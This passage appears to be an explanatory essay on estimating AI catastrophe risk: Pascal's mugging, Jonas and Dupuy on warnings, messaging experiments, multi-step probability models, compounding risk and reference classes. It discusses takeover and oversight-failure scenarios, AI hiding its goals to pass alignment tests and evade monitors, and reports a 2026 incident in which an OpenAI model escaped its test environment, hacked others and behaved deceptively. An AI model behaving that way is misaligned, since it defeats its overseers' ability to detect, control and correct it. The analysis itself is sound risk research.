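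Philosophers have also proposed changes to the calculation. Some would ignore probabilities below a threshold, such as one in a million. But if a million people could each remove a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, each of them could ignore it, and together they would leave a 50% risk in place. Others put a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be, so that the mugger can't keep raising the offer. Near the limit, though, doubling the number of victims makes almost no difference. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a story is less credible the more people's fates would depend on you if it were true, since very few people can ever be in such a position. That answers the mugger, but applied strictly it would also make someone who really was in that position reject very strong evidence of it.

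No repair has won general agreement. Tiny effects also pose a practical problem, because nobody can tell whether they help or hurt. Pascal has no better reason to think that the mugger will reward him than that some other magician will punish him for paying. Similarly, if all we know about a project is that it might change the risk by a billionth of a point, it might just as well raise the risk as lower it, for instance by drawing more people into the race. Anyone who wants money for the project should first show that it is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it.

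### Prophets who hope to be wrong

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a technology could endanger humanity as a whole, we should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He thought we can't predict the long-run effects of modern technology well enough to base the decision on a calculation, and that some of its mistakes can't be corrected. He accepted that people may usually gamble with what is theirs, but held that nobody has the right to stake the existence of humanity. For Jonas, the possibility of catastrophe can therefore be enough to forbid a course of action, however likely a good outcome is.

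The usual objection is that holding back AI could also end in catastrophe. It might mean failing to cure diseases, or being less prepared for the next pandemic. Jonas partly answered this objection. He thought people may take an extreme risk to escape an extreme evil, but not to improve a tolerable life. By that rule, the hope of great medical progress could not justify risking everyone's life, but the fear that a tyrant will build powerful AI first perhaps could. The rule therefore excludes some arguments for building AI, but it can't settle whether to build it while people disagree about which course is the gamble.

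Jonas expected people to heed the prophecy, but the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought they usually don't. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "For an Enlightened Catastrophism"), he wrote that we do not believe what we know. His example is Henri Bergson, who recalled that war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible before 1914, but quite natural once it broke out. Dupuy thought that a disaster that might not happen seems unreal to us until it happens, when it is too late to act. He therefore proposed that we treat the catastrophe as our fixed future, so that we believe in it strongly enough to prevent it.

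This leads to a paradox, because a warning that prevents a disaster also makes its own prediction false. Dupuy illustrates this with the biblical story of Jonah, who tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city. They believe him and repent, God spares them, and Jonah is angry because his prophecy has turned out false. Jonas had seen this problem too, and thought it very unfair to mock alarmists afterwards because things did not turn out so badly.

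The paradox means that an honest forecast can reduce the risk less than an exaggerated one. Suppose that when experts announce a probability *q* of catastrophe, people respond in a way that makes the real probability 0.8 − 0.6*q*. If the experts announce zero, the real risk is 80%. If they announce certain doom, it falls to 20%. The only announcement that is still accurate after people respond is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Experts can therefore bring the risk down to 20% by exaggerating, compared with 50% if they tell the truth, but they will probably look foolish when the catastrophe they called certain doesn't happen.

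Dupuy knew that if a catastrophe is certain, nobody can prevent it and there is no reason to try. He therefore kept a little uncertainty, saying that the disaster is our destiny but an accident may still spare us. This is hard to distinguish from calling the disaster very likely, and people who take "destiny" literally can still conclude that acting is pointless, as in the idle argument against calling a doctor. The calculation also leaves out that people who discover an exaggeration may discount the next warning.

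Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the paradox by making the threat conditional. If everybody believed them and nobody built superintelligence, their claim would not be false. Jonah could have done the same by adding "unless you repent". A conditional threat can be as frightening as a prophecy while leaving people something to do. But if a ban succeeded, nobody would find out whether the threat was real.

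### Do warnings of doom move people?

The calculation assumed that people try harder when they hear more alarming forecasts. If they give up instead, certain doom is the worst forecast to announce. No experiment described here compared a warning that catastrophe was possible with an otherwise identical warning that it was certain, so none tests Dupuy's proposal directly. Several test whether frightening messages change what people believe, support or do.

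The largest of them is about climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention, a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other intervention.

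The results were much worse for anything harder than sharing. Participants could search up to eight pages for certain number combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. The doom message seemed to reduce the number of trees. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who began with low to moderate belief in climate change. The researchers suggest that it may have made individual effort feel futile. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so tired participants may have had less patience for the task. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

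Messages about AI also change beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. This is useful evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but people who come to think AI more capable of catastrophe may not act to prevent one.

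A longer and more personal argument may have a larger effect, at least on an audience that came to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after Soares presented the book's case at Harvard and answered questions. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, and of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the paper as well as giving the talk. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", so the survey measured *p* but not *p′*. Someone could answer 70% and still expect governments to step in.

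Frightening people about a technology may also make them doubt the remedies. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards, readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. It was inconclusive whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. These results compare the same people before and after reading, and the distrust of testing may be justified. But testing is one of the main things advocates of regulation ask for, so a warning that weakens faith in it could undermine their case.

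It therefore matters whether people think acting will help. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna reports a master's study at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture, or nothing. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The frightening article raised the share of people giving the risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%, and increased support for a pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Support was highest after the hopeful one, apparently in part because readers thought regulation was more likely to work, although the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so these explanations are tentative.

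An experiment on charitable giving in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a similar idea. Researchers instructed an AI system to tell potential donors in concrete terms what their money would achieve, because earlier research had found that this kind of information moved people to political action. Telling people about their own share of a problem may work less well. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) found that feedback on people's carbon footprints did not change their behaviour. Emotional stories do not always work either. In the 63-country study, writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support the most. But *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that reading AI-written letters from the future's point of view raised neither parents' support for climate policy nor their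 donations.

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans repeatedly picked the most and least compelling messages about AI from sets of four. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI, argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine a danger with no precedent. But this kind of test only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. It also doesn't measure whether a message would lead people to act, for example by writing to a politician.

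More recent focus groups suggest that an actual event can make the danger believable. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious told conservative and liberal Americans about the warnings of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed like science fiction to them. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the incident may not fully explain the change. But the result is much as Dupuy would have expected, since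 people came to believe in the danger after something had happened.

In the first round, warnings of catastrophe failed to convince conservatives, but participants on both sides supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

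## How do small chances combine across many steps and many years?

People usually estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by combining smaller probabilities, and how they combine them can matter more than the numbers themselves. Catastrophe looks unlikely if it requires six things to all go wrong, but likely if preventing it requires six things to all go right. If people face a 1% risk every year instead of once, the total risk can eventually grow close to certainty.

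### When every step must go wrong

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the events *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub> all happen. Its probability is then

P(*A*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*A*<sub>2</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*A*<sub>n</sub> | *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>n−1</sub>).

Each factor is the probability of one event given that all the earlier ones have happened. The condition matters because earlier events are evidence about later ones. A burglar who has got past a locked gate probably brought tools, so he is more likely to get through the locked door than a random passer-by.

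The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that by 2070 people will have permanently lost power to AI systems that sought it against human wishes. The estimate uses a series of premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 … | Estimate | Product so far |
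|---|---|---|
| people can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| they have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
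| this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| that loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for doubt at every step. Tests may reveal many dangerous systems before anyone uses them, and smaller incidents may lead people to fix the problem in time. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is also much less severe than humans losing control. But if damage on that scale happened, people would have failed to respond to the earlier warnings, and Carlsmith thinks the outlook by then would be "dire".

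By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, and repeated that figure in a later, shorter version. Changing both of the 40% figures to 60% more than doubles the product, to almost 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the premises, the results ran from about 1% to about 40%.

The product of many probabilities is sensitive to changes in each one. Six steps with a probability of 80% each give a combined probability of 26%, and six steps at 60% each give less than 5%. Two people can therefore agree that every step is more likely than not and still disagree more than fivefold about the result.

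Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this way of reasoning is worse than imprecise, because listing enough steps can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. The chance of passing the other two was 25% on Silver's figures, but it was 74% on prediction markets.

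Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People struggle to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier steps really happened. They also forget that the same outcome may be reachable another way. For example, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump had won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, which was Silver's last stage. Finally, people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. Someone who refuses to go above 90% for any step can push any event's probability below 10% by dividing it into 22 steps.

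Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that the probabilities in his post were already conditional. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, but thought the method was still better than guessing the answer directly. Businesses use it to predict how many of the people they reach will buy something, and it works fairly well.

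A business can check each step against thousands of customers, though, and nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe. But one surprising nomination is weak evidence against the method, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's list is most useful as a set of checks. Anyone who says an estimate involves the fallacy still has to identify which step's probability is too low, or which other path to catastrophe the estimate leaves out.

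Carlsmith, who knew of the charge, replied that some outcomes really do require many things to happen, and that an argument with few premises can hide this. Carlsmith also merged the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith was trying to keep the two versions consistent. A better test is to have someone else assign probabilities to the same three premises. Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%. Both multiplied three numbers, so the number of steps can't explain the gap. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and how well people would respond if it wasn't.

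A more recent dispute shows that multiplying reasonable estimates can still give a misleadingly low risk. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from AI with the wrong goals at 2.6% by multiplying five estimates: a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it can then defeat humanity. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objects that this leaves out other paths to catastrophe, such as people using AI to kill on purpose. Bentham's Bulldog considers that danger separately and rates it higher, at 8%.

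Harms also objects to treating the possibility that people might stop as a reason to call the risk low. The 2.6% estimate already includes a 60% chance that people would catch dangerous AI and shut it down, and would be 6.5% without it. Bentham's Bulldog calls even a 2.6% risk insane and wants the world to do much more.

### When one thing going right is enough

If any of Carlsmith's premises is false, people escape that particular catastrophe, so each premise also suggests a way to survive. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with the ways to survive and describe four. They think that stories of destruction invite the charge of speculation, and that stories of survival deserve the same scrutiny.

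In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. But AI may help researchers get past such barriers by improving AI itself, and it may not need to be much cleverer than people to be dangerous. Millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons might be enough. Cappelen and colleagues also consider the next few thousand years, so the barriers would have to last much longer than decades.

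In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans AI research. Rivals would each have to give up something they want, though a serious accident might persuade them to.

In the "alignment" story, very powerful AI exists but doesn't want to destroy us. It could be indifferent to us and care only about obscure mathematics, as long as it didn't want our resources or mind our attempts to control it. But indifferent AI wouldn't make anyone much money. If one such system left for space without harming us, companies would try to build another that they could use.

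In the remaining story, "oversight", some AI systems want to destroy us, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably enough for thousands of years, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. If each has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. At 20% each, the risk is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. Their optimist, who gives every story a 90% chance, gets a risk of one in ten thousand, and their pessimist, who gives every story 10%, gets 66%. They think the difficulties facing these stories rule out the optimist's figures and leave a risk of at least 5%.

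One of their arguments for this is weaker than they suggest. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, alignment and oversight together must work at least 75% of the time to keep the total risk under 5%. Cappelen and colleagues consider that a strong commitment. But a 50% chance for each would already give 75%, so an optimist doesn't need to be very sure of either alignment or oversight.

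Yudkowsky's warning about long lists also applies here, since a list of ways to survive is also a list of things that must all fail before disaster. Someone who lists ten ways to survive and gives each a 50% chance gets a risk of about 0.1%. That would be a good reason for confidence only if the ten were independent.

The routes could easily fail together. Suppose AI will turn out to be either easy or hard to manage, with a 50% chance of each. If it is easy, each of four routes has an 80% chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Considered alone, every route still has a 50% chance. But the probability that all four fail is now

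0.5 × 0.2<sup>4</sup> + 0.5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 21%,

more than three times the 6% for independent routes. If they always failed together, it would be 50%.

The formula that Cappelen and colleagues use allows for this, because it uses the chance that each route works given that the earlier ones have failed. In this example, those chances fall from 50% to 32%, 24% and 21%, because each failure makes it more likely that AI is hard to manage. But people who fill in the formula may well write 50% four times, as Silver did.

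Some of the routes will probably fail together. Cappelen and colleagues note that if AI systems are in conflict with humanity, both alignment and oversight become harder. A system that hides its goals could pass alignment tests and also avoid detection by the people watching for misbehaviour. If companies are racing each other, a ban is less likely and everyone has less time to make the systems safe.

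One route can even hinder another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI defeats the safety measure and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to turn any accident that occurs into support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

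Routes can also work in combination. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* lists three similar routes: a technical obstacle stops progress, alignment turns out to be easy, or people halt the race. It doesn't list oversight separately, but it does consider mixtures. A technical obstacle might only delay superintelligence until 2070, and alignment might be too hard to solve in five years but not in fifty. Neither would save us alone, but together they could. Or companies might overcome either a technical obstacle or heavy regulation, but give up when they face both. A calculation that counts each route as either a complete success or a failure misses these cases and makes the risk look too high.

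Häggström uses the list to challenge people who oppose halting the race. He argues that they must be very confident that a technical obstacle exists or that alignment is easy, and that they should say how confident they are and why. This is a fair demand of anyone who says the danger is small. But someone can also oppose a halt because they think it would fail, as Amodei does, or that it would do more harm than good.

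All these calculations assume that one success is enough to prevent catastrophe. Soares thinks it is closer to the truth that many things must all go right. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, catastrophe requires all of several conditions in Carlsmith's model, while any one of several conditions can cause it in Soares's. If survival requires six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have gone right, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk is 74%. Both models use the same formula, so which is closer to the truth depends on facts about AI, such as whether good oversight can make up for bad alignment.

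### When the risk comes back every year

If the risk of catastrophe is *h* in each year, given that none has happened before, the probability of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century and a chance of over 99% within five centuries. This calculation is behind the claim that a catastrophe is inevitable in the long run, even if it is unlikely in any particular year.

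A small yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to near certainty over enough years if it stays constant, but may not if it keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the total chance of catastrophe never goes above about 9.5%, roughly the same as ten years at a constant 1%.

| Annual risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
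| stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% …) | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |

The bottom row shows that the total risk can approach 100% even when the annual risk keeps falling. As long as no single year is certain to bring disaster, this happens only if the sum of the annual risks grows without limit. In the bottom row it does, but so slowly that a catastrophe becomes more likely than not only after about 10<sup>30</sup> years. The universe is a little over 10<sup>10</sup> years old. So even if a catastrophe is inevitable in the long run, we can't infer from that how likely it is in any period we care about.

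The estimated risk can also fall without the danger changing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is perfectly safe and a 50% chance that it carries a 2% risk of catastrophe every year. The risk in the first year is 1%. If it stayed at 1% every year, the risk over a century would be 63%, but in this case it is 43% and can never exceed 50%, however long the period. Each year without a catastrophe makes it a little more likely that AI was safe all along. After a century without one, the estimated risk for the next year would be 0.2%.

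Harms makes a related point by imagining someone who goes through the century a year at a time and gives each year, including 2093, a 99% chance of survival because that "feels like a reasonable outside view". Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. But people who had lived with superintelligence until 2093 would know much more about it than people do now, and the estimate for 2093 should take that into account.

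Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk will not fall fast enough. They accept that AI may help make AI safer, but they expect safeguards to be ahead of the dangers at some times and behind them at others. Each new capability may bring a dangerous period before safeguards catch up, and the risk from these periods adds up over thousands of years. Success may even bring the next danger sooner, because developers will build stronger systems if today's seem safe.

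This is a good reason to doubt that the risk will fall by itself. It is less convincing as a case for eventual disaster, because it assumes that dangerous new capabilities keep arriving for thousands of years and that people never learn to prepare for them. Capabilities might level off. Or the most dangerous period might come early, when people first build systems they could lose control of, and systems that proved trustworthy might then help guard against the rest. In that case, most of the risk would be concentrated in a few decades, and we should ask how large it is then rather than compound a constant risk over millennia.

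People have made the same mistake about nuclear weapons. In December 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that unless governments restricted these weapons, some of them were certain to go off within ten years. He argued on statistical grounds that if enough countries had enough bombs, accident, folly or madness would set some of them off.

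No nuclear weapon exploded outside a test in those ten years. It is hard to argue that this was because governments took Snow's advice. They agreed in 1963 to stop most kinds of nuclear test, but they kept testing underground and building more bombs, and China joined the nuclear powers in 1964, much as Snow had expected. Snow was right that a constant risk becomes a near-certainty if people face it for long enough, but that could take ten years or ten thousand, and the argument gave no reason to choose ten. For an explosion within a decade to be 95% likely, the annual risk would have had to be about 26%.

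The risk also changed over time, because more bombs meant more chances for an accident, while better designs made each accident less dangerous. In 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion, because engineers had designed the bombs to prevent one in such an accident.

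Snow's failed prediction doesn't show that the danger was small. With a 26% risk each year, the chance of ten quiet years would have been only 5%, so that figure was very probably too high. But with a 1% risk each year, the chance of ten quiet years would have been 90%, and even sixty would have been more likely than not.

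## What can base rates say about a catastrophe that has never happened?

Snow predicted a nuclear explosion within ten years without a good estimate of the annual risk. Forecasters often start such an estimate from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class.

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school course on judgement and decision-making. Its members expected to finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they made that estimate, one of them, an expert on curricula, thought back over similar teams and realised that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven years.

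A forecaster then adjusts the base rate for what is special about the case. Suppose 1 driver in 20 crashes in a given year, so the odds of a crash are 1 to 19. If speeding tickets are three times as common among drivers who crash as among those who don't, the odds for a driver with a ticket are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%.

Even the starting point for a forecast of AI catastrophe is hard to find. Such a catastrophe has never happened, so its past frequency is zero. But a forecast of 0% would be absurd, because every kind of event that has happened had to happen a first time.

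### How much a clean record proves

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to get a number out of a record like this. Suppose every new technology has the same unknown chance *r* of ending humanity, and before we look at any cases, every value of *r* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After *n* technologies and no disaster, each value of *r* keeps a weight proportional to (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so high values become hard to believe. The average of *r* under these weights is

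∫ *r*(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*r* / ∫ (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*r* = 1 / (*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. After 10 harmless technologies, the chance that the next one ends humanity is 1 in 12, and after 100 it is 1 in 102. The result is the same as if we had added two imaginary cases to the record, one with a disaster and one without.

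Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of disaster by adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary success to the record. When the record is short, these imaginary cases strongly affect the estimate. With no real cases, the rule gives a 50% chance of disaster, which is implausible for something like the first wheel. After 10 cases without a disaster it gives 1 in 12, and after 100 it gives 1 in 102. Some statisticians prefer a starting assumption equivalent to adding half a disaster and half a success, which lowers those estimates to 1 in 22 and 1 in 202.

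The estimate also depends on what counts as a case. The economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list about two dozen technologies that transformed whole economies, such as writing, the steam engine and electricity. Counting those gives a risk of about 4% for the next one. Counting each of the more than 12 million patents the United States has granted instead gives a risk of less than 1 in 12 million.

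A clean record is also less reassuring about a long series of cases than about the next one. After 100 harmless technologies, the same rule still gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 ends humanity.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Assuming 5,000 years of history, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He immediately added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. Knowing how something works can also make us less confident than its record would, as when a driver who has never crashed learns that the brakes have failed.

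### Four reference classes

People in the debate about AI use several reference classes, and these point in different directions.

| Reference class | Record so far | Suggested risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | None has ended humanity | Low |
| Predictions of doom | All false | Low |
| Species that met a more capable rival | Many died out | High |
| Dangerous technologies with near misses | Narrow escapes but no global catastrophe | Uncertain, and it adds up over time |

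Hardly any new technologies could have killed everyone, so the harmlessness of the class is weak evidence about one that might. If we count only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, *n* is 2 and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 4. That figure isn't credible either, because with only two real cases it comes mostly from the imaginary ones the rule adds. We could extrapolate from the people AI alone has killed so far, though titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few such deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems people fear.

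Predictions of doom have a long history of failure. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops unharvested. If a hundred such predictions have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of being right. This is a fair reason to discount someone whose main evidence is strong conviction, but a weaker reason to discount a specific claim about how a certain kind of machine behaves. Failed prophecies of plague would similarly be a poor guide to judging a laboratory's safety report.

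The class also has a survivorship bias. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so every such prediction that anyone can check is false, however dangerous the world is. The record of technologies has the same bias.

But this doesn't make a clean record worthless. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each invent ten technologies. In half of them every technology is safe, and in the other half each one has a 20% chance of killing everybody. About 54 of the 500 civilisations in the dangerous half survive all ten, and their historians, who have seen no disasters, will badly underestimate the danger. But 500 of the 554 surviving civilisations were never in danger, so a survivor who guesses "safe" is right about 90% of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether we may reason as if we were a randomly chosen survivor. If we may, our survival is some evidence of safety, though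 weaker evidence than a record that outsiders had compiled.

Survivorship bias also matters less for disasters that leave witnesses. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and many chroniclers wrote about it. A lasting loss of human control could leave billions of people alive to notice it, so survivorship bias alone doesn't explain its absence from history.

The comparison with rival species gives a far higher number. If the dozen human ancestors that Alexander mentioned in reply to Cowen all died out after a more intelligent species appeared, Laplace's rule gives a 13 in 14 chance that the next species to face a more intelligent one will die out too. But rats, dogs and cattle have also lived alongside a far more intelligent species, and there are more of them than there would be without us. The base rate of extinction is much lower if we count every animal that has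 met humans.

But it is little reassurance about a loss of human control, since neither cattle nor protected gorillas control their own future. The bigger weakness of this class is that companies choose how to train AI systems and can test them before release, while gorillas had no such control over how humans developed.

Close calls are evidence about the risk of a dangerous technology even when there has been no disaster. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Suppose there have been ten such close calls in 80 years, and each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war. The annual risk would be about 0.6%, and the risk over a century would be nearly 50%. If each had only a 0.1% chance, the risk over a century would be just over 1%.

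Nobody knows which of these figures is closer, because people can credit the same avoided disaster to luck or to safeguards that worked. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam had struck shuttles on many flights without bringing one down, and NASA managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. People could likewise see the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment in 2026 as a near miss or as a sign that companies catch such problems while they are still small.

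Another reference class is technologies that people have declined to develop. It is mainly evidence about whether anyone will build dangerous AI, not about what would happen if they did.

### Why not just pick the right class?

The philosopher John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that every person and event belongs to countless classes. A man of fifty may also be a smoker, a cyclist and the son of parents who lived to ninety, and each of these groups has a different death rate. In a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek argued that this difficulty affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He concluded that a probability is always relative to some condition. The man has one probability of dying this year given that he is a fifty-year-old smoker and another given that he cycles, but facts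 about frequencies don't establish either one as the chance that he dies.

The traditional advice is to use the narrowest reference class that still has reliable statistics. This works for life insurance because companies have data on thousands of fifty-year-old smokers. For AI, the classes with many members don't resemble it much. Closer classes have almost no members, and the narrowest, AI that surpasses humans, is still empty.

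Hájek's point still leaves some comparisons better than others. A comparison is more relevant if the members of its class share the features that are supposed to make AI dangerous, such as acting on goals that its makers didn't intend. The printing press doesn't share these features. The Neanderthals' case shares some of them, because they faced a capable rival with goals of its own. But even when a comparison is relevant, the frequency of catastrophe in its class isn't necessarily the right probability for AI.

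Debaters often invoke the "outside view" without saying which reference class they chose. Kahneman used the phrase to mean ignoring a project's details and looking at the statistics of similar projects, as the curriculum expert did. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had since applied it to much else, such as extrapolating trends, deferring to a crowd, or feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. His lists of things people called the outside view and the inside view both included the same well-known model of when powerful AI would arrive.

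Calling a hunch an "outside view" can give it the credibility of a tested method. Someone who says AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a data set or may just find the idea weird, and you can't tell which without asking. Harms's imaginary forecaster, who gave every year a 99% chance of survival, had no data set.

Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the phrase for good and name the method they were using. One reader replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" without making those words useless. Another defended a broad distinction between arguments from patterns and arguments from mechanisms. That distinction seems useful, but Kokotajlo's advice still holds against both replies, because a person who means "pattern" can still say which pattern. Kokotajlo also accepted Yudkowsky's correction that a real reference class needs many cases and a close analogy. By that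 standard, the four classes in the table are only analogies.

### What forecasters expect

If no reference class gives the right number, we can ask people who are good at weighing several of them. The largest such attempt before the recent boom in AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars about a year ahead. Participants made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning.

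Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more the closer they came. The hope is that if everybody is trying to work out the truth, the best guess about the others' answers is also the truth. But the method could equally reward people for knowing what their peers tend to believe, whether or not it is true.

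The table gives the median forecasts reported by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. Of the experts, it includes only the about 30 who specialised in AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
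| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

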